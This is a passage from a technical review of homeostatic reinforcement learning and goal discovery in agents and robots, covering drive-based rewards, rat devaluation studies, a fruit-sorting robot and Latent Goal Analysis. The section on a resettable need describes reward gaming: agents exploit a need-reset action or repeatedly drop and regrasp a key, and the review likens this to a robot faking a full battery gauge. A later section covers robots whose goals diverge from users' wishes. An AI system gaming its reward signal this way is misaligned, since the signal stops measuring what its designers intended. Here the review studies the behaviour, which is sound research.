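| 3 | 3 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same food is five times as rewarding when the agent's energy is three units low as when it is one unit low. The food is less rewarding if the agent is also cold, and eating at full energy is a punishment because it takes the agent past its set point.

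These effects depend on the shape of the drive. With straight-line distance, every reward in the first two rows would be 1. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require *n* > *m* > 1. Several later simulations use the squared distance instead (*n* = 2, *m* = 1). Their agents still value food more when they are hungry, but being cold doesn't reduce its value.

### Why this reward keeps the agent near its set point

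Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that collects as much of this reward as possible also stays as close as possible to its set point. If the drive starts at *D*₀ and then takes the values *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on, the return is

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + … = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The agent can't change *D*₀, so it can increase its return only by reducing the later drives. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and two courses of action both reduce the drive from 9 to 0, one through 4 and 1 and the other through 16 and 4. The first has a return of 8.51 and the second 7.04, so the agent prefers the first, which avoids the large deviation.

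The result depends on three conditions. First, γ must be less than 1. Without discounting, both courses of action above have a return of 9, because the agent can make up for any deviation later without lowering its return.

Second, the proof compares only paths that end at the set point. A run that ends after *T* steps with the drive at *D*ₜ loses a further γᵀ⁻¹*D*ₜ, the same amount it would lose by staying at that drive forever. Death therefore has no special penalty, so the designer must ensure that fatal conditions have a high drive.

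Third, the agent must estimate correctly how an outcome will affect its body. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals judge food and water by taste and smell as they consume them, because digestion is slow. They cite a 1969 experiment in which David McFarland trained thirsty birds to peck a green key for water, then disconnected it and introduced a yellow one. Birds that received water in the mouth from the yellow key soon switched to it, but birds that received the same amount directly in the stomach did not.

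Reducing the birds' thirst was therefore not enough to teach them which key to peck. They also had to sense what had reduced it. Such sensations can mislead, however. Sweetness usually accompanies calories, but animals will also work for saccharin, which is sweet and has none. Reviewers of Keramati and Gutkin's paper for the journal eLife objected that obesity and drug-taking are clearly not homeostatic. The published version models overeating by adding a bonus for very tasty food, which keeps the agent eating beyond its set point.

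### Learning to walk in order to eat

An agent has to move to find food, so one that is rewarded only for regulating its body may also learn to use its limbs. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reports that whole-body movement emerged this way in the simulations in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2024). An earlier paper from the same group, *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021), compared several ways of calculating the reward and found that the change in drive worked best.

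Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024). The robot lives in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls, and each colour supplies a different nutrient. Both nutrient levels fall steadily, and eating one ball replaces about 33 seconds' worth of that nutrient's loss. The robot dies if either level goes too far above or below its set point.

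The reward was 100 times the fall in squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for tilting the body and using force at the joints. The researchers included these penalties to make training easier, so the reward wasn't based purely on internal needs. After about 150 million training steps, the agents walked to the food and chose the colour they were short of.

The body's metabolism also affected what the agents learned. In one version, a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other. Agents with this metabolism ate only when they were short of both nutrients, even though the reward function was the same.

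The designers also made the task easier by giving the agent sensors that reported the distance to the nearest ball of each colour in 20 directions. The agent had to learn what each colour was good for and how to reach the balls, but it didn't have to learn to pick out food from its surroundings or tell the two kinds apart.

Other simulations have produced a wider range of behaviour. In *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, an agent in the survival game Crafter learned to find food and water, attack enemies and build shelters. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports that agents began to plan ahead when resources were sparse. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to warm itself before it got cold, when a cue signalled that its temperature was about to drop.

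The behaviour that emerges still depends on what the designer includes in the drive. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes an experiment with pairs of agents that each had to maintain homeostasis to survive. Agents helped their partner only when the partner's deviation from its set point was part of their own drive. Being able to observe the partner's condition was not enough.

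### When the food moves

A need-driven agent may learn where food is without learning to look for it. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, Yoshida (2025) gave agents a choice between resting and trying one of three places, only one of which had food. The right place gave food 90% of the time, and at each step the food had a 1% chance of moving. An agent that started at its set point and found no food would die after 20 steps.

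An agent that received only its current energy level as input survived only if the food stayed in one place. Another agent, which had a memory and also received its previous action, learned to change places when the food moved, even though its network's weights stayed fixed during the test. An agent that received its previous reward as a direct input learned fastest.

The first agent was at a disadvantage because its input contained no information about where the food was. Still, the comparison shows that an agent needs both a correct definition of the need and the ability to connect a change in its internal state with what it did just before.

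### A need the agent can reset

Keramati and Gutkin's proof describes the best possible behaviour, which an agent may never learn. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this in a grid world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent received a reward for completing the task and another for relieving three growing needs: to explore, to grasp and to open things. The last two match steps in the task, so the designer had effectively supplied the subgoals.

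Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that instantly reset all three needs to zero. This seemed unlikely to do much harm, because the needs could yield at most 0.75 reward per run, less than an agent could earn by completing the task. On every layout Metoyer checked, the best course of action he found used the reset once or twice and still completed the task.

Agents with the reset learned to complete the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they learned in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. The agents with the reset kept choosing almost at random, rather than learning to press it all the time.

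This is probably partly because even random presses keep the needs close to zero, so picking up the key or opening the door reduces them very little. The agent then loses the reward that would have guided it through the task. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no need-based reward still learned the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for each press solved the problem in every run.

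An agent with no task reward would be worse off, since its best policy would be to press the reset at every step. If it grouped its successes by their effect on the needs, it would also find that most of them involved the reset. The agent would be like a robot that learns to set its battery gauge to "full" while the battery runs down. The method would work correctly on the signal it received, but that signal would no longer measure the need.

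When their needs grew quickly, some agents without the reset found a different shortcut, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the need to grasp. This was a poor strategy even by their own reward, because the other two needs kept growing.

### A goal or a set of habits?

*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) suggests that rewards based on internal states could let agents identify subgoals that depend on context. The four-legged agent goes to blue food when it is short of the blue nutrient. It may do so because it expects to reach the food and has a use for it. But training may have given it a large set of habits, such as turning left when the blue level is low and a blue ball is on the left. Either would produce the same behaviour in the field where it trained.

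The agent's sensitivity to hunger doesn't settle the question, because the agent could have learned a separate habit for each combination of the two nutrient levels. Both levels are inputs to its policy, and it experienced many combinations during training. The agent also keeps no list of desired states that we could inspect.

Psychologists have the same difficulty with rats, and they use a test called outcome devaluation. The experimenter makes the outcome of an action worthless, then checks whether the animal stops performing the action at once. In a classic experiment from 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson worked with two kinds of food pellet:

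1. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of pellet. They received the other kind for free.
2. With the lever removed, the experimenters paired one kind of pellet with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. For some rats this was the kind they had earned, and for others it was the free kind.
3. The lever returned, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

The rats pressed the lever less if the pellets they had earned by pressing it were now associated with nausea. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing led to something unpleasant. They must have combined two things they already knew, that the lever produced this food and that they no longer wanted it. Nausea alone doesn't explain the difference, because the rats with an aversion to the free pellets had been just as sick.

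Long training can remove this sensitivity. Adams (1982) found that devaluation still affected rats' behaviour after 100 rewarded presses, but not after 500. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) notes that extensively trained animals often continue an action after its outcome has lost its value. Psychologists call such behaviour habitual, and call behaviour goal-directed if it changes as soon as the outcome is devalued.

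### What the test would reveal about an agent

The charging robot shows why an agent might fail. Suppose it has learned, by ordinary trial and error, the values of the moves that lead to its charging plate. A fault then makes the plate drain the battery. Someone lifts the robot onto the plate a few times so that it experiences the drain, then puts it back in the doorway.

The robot will set off for the plate as before. Each correction changes only the value of the latest move, and the robot made none of the moves along the route while someone was carrying it. To learn to avoid the plate, it would have to drive there repeatedly, because the lower value would spread back along the route by only about one step per trip. A robot that had separately learned that the route leads to the plate and that the plate drains its battery could stop going there immediately.

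Researchers often call the first kind of learning model-free and the second model-based, because the second uses a model of what actions lead to. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that an agent could also pass the test without a full model, by storing which states usually follow from its behaviour separately from how valuable those states are. Some researchers doubt that habits are the same as model-free learning. According to *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), recent accounts attribute habits to repetition instead.

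### Learning what food is worth when hungry

In the 1990s, Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that a change in hunger often doesn't automatically alter the value of food. In one experiment, well-fed rats learned to press a lever for a new kind of food pellet. The experimenters then made some of the rats hungry and tested all of them without giving any pellets. The hungry rats pressed no more than the well-fed ones, unless they had previously eaten those pellets while hungry.

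Conversely, rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever after they had eaten their fill, unless they had already tried the pellets on a full stomach. An animal often has to experience an outcome in a particular state of need to learn what the outcome is worth in that state. Dickinson and Balleine called this process incentive learning.

The rats were hungry and knew that the lever produced pellets, but they still didn't press more. This is a problem for the simplest reading of the drive formula, in which an agent that knows how much energy a pellet contains immediately values it more when hungry. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their agent that works this way.

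An agent that learns values by trial and error has to practise pressing the lever while hungry, whereas the rats only had to eat the pellets while hungry. That experience raised the value of the pellets to the rats, so every action they knew would produce pellets became more attractive. This suggests that an agent looking for goals should record how large the need was at each success, as well as what satisfied it.

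### Have artificial agents taken the test?

Researchers have simulated devaluation in models of rat behaviour. These models often have separate goal-directed and habitual parts, so the designer has built in the distinction that the test is meant to detect. The agent in *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) can also act out of habit or towards a goal, but it receives the desired observation as an input instead of discovering it.

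None of the need-driven agents above appears to have had a full devaluation test. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues came closest with an experiment in which they changed the food after training so that red and blue balls contained the same mixture of nutrients. In tests where the mixture was mostly the red nutrient, agents that were short of the blue nutrient still tended to collect blue balls, although these now gave them too much of the red one. The researchers suggest that the agents did this because of what they had learned in training.

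This looks like a habit, but the agents had little chance to behave otherwise, because the researchers had switched off learning before the test. Eating the changed food couldn't teach them anything lasting about it. Adams and Dickinson's rats could learn about the pellets before they returned to the lever. Yoshida's agent with a memory could adapt without changing its weights, but it did so by trying a place and finding no food there. In a devaluation test, the agent has to change its behaviour before it gets such feedback.

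A proper test would be easier to run on a machine than on a rat. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a trained machine can be copied exactly, which provides an ideal comparison. Researchers could make two copies of the four-legged agent and leave learning switched on. They would place blue balls directly at the feet of both copies, but make the balls harmful to only one. Both copies would then return to the field, where the researchers would remove each blue ball just before the agent reached it. If both copies set off for the blue balls equally often from the start, the approach was a habit. An agent that stored need-satisfying states as explicit goals could instead remove blue food from its goals.

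## A robot that turns satisfied needs into goals: fruit sorting with e-MDB

The epistemic Multilevel Darwinist Brain (e-MDB), a control system for robots, stores goals, which an agent trained to reduce a drive doesn't have to do. When a robot's action satisfies one of its needs, e-MDB keeps the resulting state as an example of a goal and trains a classifier to recognise others like it. Fallas Hernández and colleagues tested whether a robot using e-MDB to sort fruit by weight could also find the subgoals that lead to a goal.

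### From a need to a goal

The chain from needs to goals comes from *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots* (Romero, Bellas and colleagues, 2020). The designer gives each need a drive that depends on how far the robot's internal state is from an ideal one, as in homeostatic reinforcement learning. The robot then has to learn which states of its surroundings lower the drive, and these become its goals.

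A goal's utility is the size of the change in the drive. Most states have no utility, so the robot also estimates each state's expected utility, which is the chance of reaching the goal from there multiplied by the goal's utility. If a goal has a utility of 0.8 and the robot reaches it from a doorway half the time, the doorway's expected utility is 0.4. The robot can find the goal by moving towards states with higher expected utility, as it would with values in ordinary reinforcement learning.

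A robot may wander for a long time before it satisfies any need. The designer therefore adds cognitive drives, which reward exploration and learning.

### Goals and starting points as learned classes

In e-MDB, a goal is a perceptual class built from the states in which the robot obtained a reward. A second kind of perceptual class, the P-node, contains the states from which a particular action led to a particular goal. For example, the P-node for putting a fruit in the "accepted" basket contains states in which the robot has weighed a fruit and found it good. In the options framework, the goal is the set *G* and the P-node is the start set.

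*DREAM Architecture* (2020) describes P-nodes that a Baxter robot learned while trying to put objects into baskets. The objects and baskets could be anywhere, so the P-nodes had to cover whole regions of possible positions.

Another unit, the C-node, connects a P-node and a goal to the policy that leads from one to the other. It becomes active only if the robot is in the right environment, its current state belongs to the P-node and the goal is active. A robot with a full battery should therefore be able to ignore its charger without losing the policy for reaching it. If several policies are available, the robot follows the one with the highest activation.

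In the fruit-sorting experiment, each class is a small neural network. It takes the robot's ten sensor readings and outputs a number between 0 and 1 indicating whether the state belongs to the class. The network learns from states that belong to the class and states that don't, using only the latest 400 examples, and it trains only when its prediction was wrong.

A network is more flexible than the intersection that the blocks-world agent used. Suppose the robot can succeed with a fruit in either gripper. No single gripper reading is the same in every success, so an intersection would drop both readings, but a network can learn to accept either. A mislabelled example also does no lasting harm, because it eventually leaves the store. But examples of a rare way of succeeding leave the store too, so the network may forget that way.

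Networks can still learn by-products. If the light on a nearby button was on in every success and off in every failure, nothing in the training data would lead the network to ignore it.

### Deciding when a class is ready to use

A new class may be wrong because the robot has seen only a few examples. The robot therefore keeps a confidence value for each class:

*C* = (*P*ₜ₋₁ + *P*ₜ₋₂ + … + *P*ₜ₋ₙ) / *N*

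Each *P* is 1 if the network classified a past state correctly and 0 if it did not. The sum covers the last *N* classifications, so the confidence *C* is the share of them that were correct. If *N* is 50, for example, 48 correct classifications give a confidence of 0.96.

This measure can be misleading if members of the class are rare. If only 4% of the states belonged to a class, a network that rejected every state would also score 0.96. Fallas Hernández and colleagues give more weight to the rarer label during training, which should discourage the network from rejecting every state, but the confidence formula has no such correction.

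### Two ways to find a subgoal

The top-down rule works backwards from a goal. Once the robot's confidence in a P-node passes a threshold, the P-node becomes a new goal, and the robot receives a reward whenever it reaches one of the P-node's states. The robot then learns which states lead to those states, and these form another P-node that can also become a goal. Konidaris and Barto's skill chaining also builds a chain of skills backwards from a goal.

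The bottom-up rule looks for connections between classes that the robot has already learned, perhaps while doing something else. It compares each goal with the P-nodes of other goals:

| Relation | Example | Does the robot link them? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal lies inside the P-node | Goal: fruit in the left gripper. P-node: fruit in either gripper | Yes |
| The P-node lies inside the goal | Goal: scale active. P-node: good fruit weighed | Yes |
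| They overlap only partly | Goal: button light on. P-node: fruit in either gripper | No |
| They do not overlap | Goal: button light on. P-node: button light off | No |

In the first row, reaching the goal always puts the robot in a state where the next action works. In the second, it does so only sometimes, because the fruit on the scale may be bad. The researchers still accept the second link, since reaching the goal makes it possible for the next action to work.

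The chance is better than it looks in this case because another P-node covers bad fruit, so one of the two baskets is right whichever kind is on the scale. But the rule compares only one pair of classes at a time and does not check whether other P-nodes cover the remaining cases. A goal as broad as "there is a fruit on the table" could contain many P-nodes, and the robot would treat it as a subgoal for all of them even if reaching it hardly helped.

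When the robot links two goals, the later goal passes some of its activation back to the earlier one. The robot therefore pursues the subgoal whenever the final goal is active. The activation weakens at each link, so the robot still prefers the final goal if it can skip a step. Before adding a link, the robot checks that it won't create a loop.

### The fruit-sorting test

The robot has to pick up a fruit from the far side of a table, put it on a scale, and then place it in the basket on its right if the fruit is good or the one on its left if it is bad. The position of the scale varies and neither arm can reach the whole table, so the robot may have to pass a small fruit from one gripper to the other, or put a large one down in the middle and pick it up with the other arm. The button with a light is unrelated to sorting.

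The ten sensor readings are the distance and angle of the scale, the distance and angle of the nearest fruit, the size of the fruit, whether each gripper is holding a fruit, whether the scale is active, its assessment of the fruit, and whether the button's light is on. The robot chooses from eight ready-made policies. Seven are for picking up, weighing, accepting, rejecting, passing and putting down fruit, and for pressing the button. The eighth, "ask nicely", requests more fruit from the experimenter.

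The researchers wanted the robot to bring knowledge from earlier experience, so they divided its training into four phases. Fallas Hernández, Martínez Alonso and colleagues give the timing in a shorter paper, *Mechanisms for Autonomous Sub-goal Discovery in Lifelong Robotic Learning*:

1. In trials 1 to 20, the robot explored with the scale switched off.
2. Up to trial 125, it could satisfy a drive by placing a fruit in the middle of the table.
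3. In trials 126 to 150, it explored with the scale switched on.
4. In the remaining trials, up to 750, it could satisfy a drive by sorting a fruit correctly.

Another drive made the robot try to repeat unexpected effects. If one of its on/off sensors switched on unexpectedly, for example because a fruit had activated the scale, the robot created a goal for that effect. It pursued the goal until its confidence exceeded 0.95, then dropped it.

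The researchers ran each method ten times, with at most 20 steps per trial. For comparison, they trained a robot that received a reward for every action that brought it closer to sorting the fruit.

| Method | When the robot is rewarded for the task | Steps per trial after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at every step | After each useful action | About 4 |
| Top-down and bottom-up rules | Only when it sorts a fruit | About 5 |
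| Top-down rule only | Only when it sorts a fruit | About 11 |

With both rules, then, the robot came within about one step of the guided robot, although nobody rewarded it for the steps in between.

### Why working backwards stopped early

With only the top-down rule, the robot worked back from sorted fruit to two subgoals, "good fruit weighed" and "bad fruit weighed". It got no further because the P-nodes for reaching these subgoals never passed the confidence threshold and so could not become goals.

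Fallas Hernández and colleagues do not explain why. A likely reason is that the robot can't tell whether a fruit is good before weighing it. Its sensors measure size but not weight, so good and bad fruit could produce the same readings. If half of the fruit were good and quality were unrelated to size, no network could predict "good fruit weighed" correctly more than half the time. The goal "scale active" avoids the problem because the robot can reach it with any fruit.

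The robot had already created that goal during the third phase, when the scale first responded to a fruit. At the start of the sorting phase, it was still practising how to activate the scale, which often left it with a weighed fruit to sort. Around trials 375 to 400, it had learned the effect well enough that it stopped pursuing the goal, and its performance got worse. The goal stayed in memory but had no connection to sorting.

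The bottom-up rule made that connection. "Scale active" contained the P-nodes for both accepting and rejecting fruit, so the robot linked it to the goal of sorting. From then on, the need to sort fruit kept the scale goal active even after the robot had mastered it.

This is good evidence that old goals can help with a new task, but the researchers arranged the training so that a useful old goal was available. They also deliberately started the final phase while the robot was still learning to use the scale. They report no run without the earlier phases, so we can't tell how well the bottom-up rule would work for a robot whose past experience was less relevant.

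### The same goal twice

After training with both rules, the robot had 16 goals. Four concern its own learning, such as reaching a new state or creating a subgoal. The other 12 refer to the table, but they include two copies of "fruit in the left gripper" and two of "fruit in the right gripper". With only the top-down rule, the robot had 17 goals and also stored "button light on" twice.

The top-down rule probably created these copies by working backwards through actions that undo each other. To turn the light on, the robot must press the button while the light is off, so "light off" becomes a subgoal. Reaching that subgoal requires pressing the button while the light is on, so "light on" becomes a subgoal again. Passing a fruit between the grippers would have the same effect. The robot checks for loops when it links existing goals, but this apparently doesn't stop the top-down rule from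 creating a new copy.

Duplicates waste experience, since the robot has to train a separate network for each one. They also show that a robot can find goals without recognising that two of them are the same. Fallas Hernández and colleagues say that their more abstract goals help reduce duplication. The robot with both rules had fewer duplicates and formed the general goal "fruit in either gripper", but the robot with only the top-down rule did too.

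The researchers named all these goals themselves, working out what each network had learned from the goal tree and the states the network accepted. They show that the scale goal covers both good and bad fruit, while each P-node covers only one kind. They do not report how often each network was right on new states, or whether any network had learned by-products.

### What the designers supplied

The abstracts of both papers mention tests with a real robot, but the results above come from a simulator of the task, which the researchers used to collect data faster. These results therefore don't show how well the method works when the robot drops fruit or has faulty sensors.

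The designers also gave the robot a lot of help. The camera system had already identified the fruit and the scale, so the robot didn't have to discover that these objects existed. The eight policies were complete skills, so it only had to learn when to use each one. With 20 steps and eight policies to choose from, it could find a correct sequence of three or four actions by chance fairly often. A robot that had to learn how to close its gripper would have far fewer successes to learn from.

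Unlike the need to keep a battery charged, the need to sort fruit came with a final goal that the designers had already chosen, because they wrote a drive that fell when the robot put a fruit in the right basket. The robot had to learn to recognise that goal from its sensors, but its real discoveries were the subgoals. Romero and colleagues' theory allows for needs that leave the goal open, but this experiment didn't include one.

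### Needs, missions and goals

A drive for sorting fruit reflects what a user wants rather than what keeps the robot running. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) provide a framework for both in a paper they revised in 2025 and renamed *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*. In this framework, a purpose is anything people want the robot to do, learn or avoid, as long as they can state it without referring to a particular place.

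Inside the robot, a purpose is either a built-in need or a mission learned from its users. A mission could be "sort fruit into different containers". The goal for this mission might be to have bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate in one kitchen, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another.

The framework describes this relation with a function *f* that translates what the robot observes into the terms of the purpose. If *P* is the set of outcomes that satisfy the purpose, the robot's goal in a given place is

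*G* = {*o* : *f*(*o*) is in *P*}

where *o* is an observation. For example, *f* might translate an image of two apples in a basket into "two fruits in a container". If the purpose is to have one to three fruits in a container, this image belongs to the goal. The robot and the user have different senses, so their goals consist of different observations. They are aligned if both sets of observations correspond to the same states of the world.

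The formula defines the goal, but the robot still has to find it, so the grounding problem remains. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that a robot whose mission is to sort fruit could identify the fruits and containers in front of it, then imagine an arrangement that fits the mission. For a need, the robot could explore and store the states that satisfy that need.

### The charger and the smile

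The 2024 version of the paper illustrates this with an imagined robot in two simple grid worlds. Each world contains a charger and a person. The robot has an energy need and a social need, and it makes eight trips:

| Trip | World | Time | What the robot reaches | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Day | Charger, with a full battery | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | Day | Smiling person | Social: 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Day | Smiling person, by another route | Social: 1 |
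| 4 | 2 | Day | Smiling person, then charger with a nearly empty battery | Social: 1; energy: about 1 |
| 5 | 2 | Night | Sleeping person | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | Night | Charger, with a half-empty battery | Energy: 0.5 |
| 7 | 1 | Night | Charger, with a full battery | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | Night | Sleeping person | 0 |

The robot then reviews its records and groups the changes in utility by context. It finds that the charger is useful when its battery is low but not when the battery is full, and that visiting a person is rewarding by day but not at night. Its records therefore include how large the need was, as Dickinson and Balleine's experiments with hungry rats suggest they should.

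The researchers made up the trips and their results, and they assume that a clustering algorithm would find these contexts. The example still shows what such an algorithm might get wrong. The social need depends on the person smiling, but in these eight trips smiles and daytime always occur together. The robot could therefore wrongly expect to satisfy the need when the person is taking an afternoon nap.

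The imagined energy need provides utility only while the robot is touching a charger, so the designer has already written the charger into it.

### When the robot's goals are not the user's

In the next part of the scenario, the user adds missions to change the robot's behaviour. The robot now gains an extra 1 for visiting people by day and up to 1 for recharging at night, but loses 10 for visiting people at night. If it visits a person at night and then recharges, its total for these missions is −9. The user has to watch the robot to find out which instructions are missing. For example, the bonus for recharging at night may be too small to stop the robot from recharging during the day, in which case the user would have to discourage that too.

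Baldassarre and colleagues see a more general problem with robots that choose their own goals, because signals such as novelty carry no information about what the user wants. A robot that follows these signals may use its limited time to learn a little about everything, including much that nobody needs, and may behave in ways its users dislike. The fruit-sorting robot is a small example because it created goals for the light on the button, although the light had nothing to do with its task.

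How much freedom the robot should have also depends on what the user wants. Some users will be satisfied if the robot can reliably produce one state that fulfils the purpose, such as any arrangement with the fruit in containers. Broad exploration is much more useful to users who want the robot to master as many such states as possible, so that they can ask for a particular one later.

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, used a language model to narrow the exploration. Their system builds on LEXA, an earlier method in which a robot seeks out situations whose outcomes it can't yet predict and learns to recreate images from its own experience. The new system adds the following steps:

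1. The user states a purpose aloud, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects".
2. An object detector lists the objects in the scene, and the language model picks the relevant ones.
3. The robot's arm starts near one of these objects.
4. The robot earns extra reward for being within 15 cm of a relevant object and for lifting it by at least 5 cm. These two rewards count as much as each other and as the original reward for unpredictable outcomes.

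The researchers tested this with a simulated arm, three coloured cubes and two boxes. They gave the trained robot 24 goals as images, which included arm postures and reaching a cube, pushing it or putting it in a box. The new system did much better than LEXA and the researchers' own version of ALAN, a related method, on goals that involved the cube named in the purpose. It learned to put that cube in a box, which the other methods did not begin to learn, but it did somewhat worse with the other cube.

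Focusing exploration therefore helped, but the language model contributed little. It only had to pick out the blue or green objects from a short list, and the researchers report no test of purposes that require more reasoning. The researchers also supplied the rewards for approaching and lifting a cube, and lifting is an essential part of putting a cube in a box. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the new system had only three training runs for each purpose.

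### Writing the drives with a language model

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues gave language models a larger role in e-MDB. One model discusses the user's request with them until they agree that it has understood. Another breaks the request down into missions, and a third writes a drive function for each mission. For example, if the user wants a red apple on the right-hand side of the table, the drive is

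*D* = max(0, 0.5 − *x*)

where *x* is the apple's position from left to right. The drive is 0.3 when the apple is at 0.2, and it falls to 0 when the apple reaches the middle of the table at 0.5.

In a test of the whole system, the robot had to put a red cylinder in a box, and press a button if the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently succeeded in three or four steps, close to the minimum.

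However, the language models had already identified a subgoal for the robot. For the apple task, the list of missions includes "red apple in hand" as well as "red apple on the right side". The fruit-sorting robot had to discover subgoals like having a fruit in its gripper. In the apple task, holding the apple has its own drive, so the robot only has to learn which actions lower that drive.

The drives can also be wrong. The model generated drives for three tasks from requests it had already clarified with a user, and an expert checked them. For the hardest task, stacking cylinders by size, 6 of 15 attempts produced invalid drives. A robot that learned its goals from these invalid drives could build the wrong stack even if it grouped its successes perfectly.

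Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute most of the failures to requests that were still ambiguous. Repeated attempts produced essentially the same drives when a request was clear, but often produced different ones when it was ambiguous. They suggest that the robot could ask the user another question when the drives differ, before it starts to learn.

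## Recovering goals from a reward signal, and whether one answer exists

The fruit-sorting robot learned its goals from examples of states where it had received a reward. An agent that can predict its reward for every situation and action might be able to calculate the goal instead. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, developed a method called Latent Goal Analysis to do this. They showed that it can extract a goal from practically any reward function, but also that infinitely many goals fit the same function.

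### Goals as descriptions of a reward

Rolf and Asada define a goal as an equivalence set of world states that an agent, in a given situation, wants to bring about by its own action. "Equivalence set" means that the differences between these states don't matter to the agent. By this definition, "get as much reward as possible" is not a goal, because no particular result would count as achieving it. A sunny day isn't a goal either, because the agent can't bring it about.

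An agent could bring about many results that it has no reason to want, so something must distinguish the goals from the rest. If a teacher did this, the agent would not have developed the goals itself. The statistics of the agent's observations show what is common but not what is desirable, which leaves reward. Rolf and Asada conclude that rewards determine what an agent wants, and that a goal only describes this more abstractly. The reward can come from any source, including the reduction of a drive.

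They add that an agent can't learn goals without also learning to detect the effects of its own actions, which they call self-detection. It has to express goals and effects in the same terms to compare them. For example, an arm reaching for a cup needs the positions of its hand and the cup in the same coordinates.

### Splitting a reward into a goal and an outcome

Latent Goal Analysis rewrites the reward for taking action *a* in context *c* as

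*r*(*c*, *a*) = −‖*h*(*c*) − *f*(*a*)‖² + *e*_c(*c*) + *e*_a(*a*)

The context is whatever the agent senses before it acts. The terms have the following meanings:

- *h*(*c*) is the goal in this context, expressed as a point in a space with few dimensions.
- *f*(*a*) is the outcome of the action, expressed as a point in the same space.
- −‖*h*(*c*) − *f*(*a*)‖² is a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the goal and the outcome.
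- *e*_c(*c*) is the part of the reward that depends only on the context, so the agent can't influence it.
- *e*_a(*a*) is the part that depends only on the action, such as the cost of effort.

Engineers who program a robot arm usually write *h* and *f* by hand. Rolf and Asada instead recover them from the reward. The formula covers a single decision. In a longer task, the agent would have to replace the immediate reward with the expected return, which it would need another method to learn.

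Suppose a robot has a telescopic arm with two sections, which it can extend by *a*₁ and *a*₂ metres. A charging pad is *x* metres away, and the robot also senses the brightness *b* of a lamp. It has learned to predict its reward from these four numbers:

*r* = −(*x* − *a*₁ − *a*₂)² = −*x*² + 2*xa*₁ + 2*xa*₂ − (*a*₁ + *a*₂)²

The robot has no information about what the numbers stand for. To find the goal, it looks at the terms that combine the context with the action, because only these affect which action is best in which context. Half of each coefficient goes into a matrix:

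| | *a*₁ | *a*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 |

The method then has three steps:

1. Apply singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into patterns. Each pattern pairs one combination of rows with one combination of columns, and its singular value measures its strength. This matrix has singular values of 1.41 and 0.
2. Keep the strongest patterns. Here there is only one. It gives the rows *x* and *b* weights of 1 and 0, and both columns a weight of 0.71. The goal must therefore be a multiple of *x*, and the outcome a multiple of *a*₁ + *a*₂.
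3. Choose the two multiples so that *e*_c and *e*_a are as small as possible. If *h* = *x* and *f* = *a*₁ + *a*₂, both are zero.

The robot has discovered that it should match the total extension of its arm to *x*, and that the lamp is irrelevant. Extensions of 1 and 2 metres are equivalent to extensions of 2 and 1. A realistic reward function has many patterns, and the agent can drop the weak ones if it accepts some loss of accuracy.

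### Tests on news readers and a robot arm

Rolf and Asada tested the method on 1,607,525 events recorded on Yahoo's front page during one day in October 2011. The task was to choose which news teaser to feature for each visitor. The context was 116 yes-or-no facts about the visitor, the action was one of 49 teasers, and the reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

The baseline was a bilinear model, which also places visitors and articles in a shared space but scores each pair by multiplying their coordinates instead of measuring a distance. The researchers estimated how many clicks each method would have earned compared with choosing teasers at random.

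| Method | Dimensions | Clicks compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Goal Analysis | 0 | 2.06 times |
| Latent Goal Analysis | 5 | Over 2.25 times |
| Bilinear model | 8 | About 2.15 times |

With no dimensions, only *e*_a remains, which measures how popular each article is overall. Most of the improvement over chance could therefore come from popularity alone. The researchers also don't mention holding out any test data. The result shows that the method can compress a reward function well, but nobody could check whether the goals made sense, because Yahoo had removed the meanings of the 116 facts.

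The goals were easier to interpret in a second experiment, with a simulated three-jointed arm. The reward measured visual saliency, roughly how much eye-catching detail fell within the agent's field of view. Reaching earned no reward of its own, but a view of the hand and an object close together contained more detail than a view of either alone.

The context consisted of the object's position, the hand's previous position and two random numbers. The action was three joint angles. While learning *h* and *f*, the agent practised reaching the goals *h* produced. In five runs of a million steps each, *h* came to represent the object's position and *f* the hand's position. By the end, the hand touched the object in every test.

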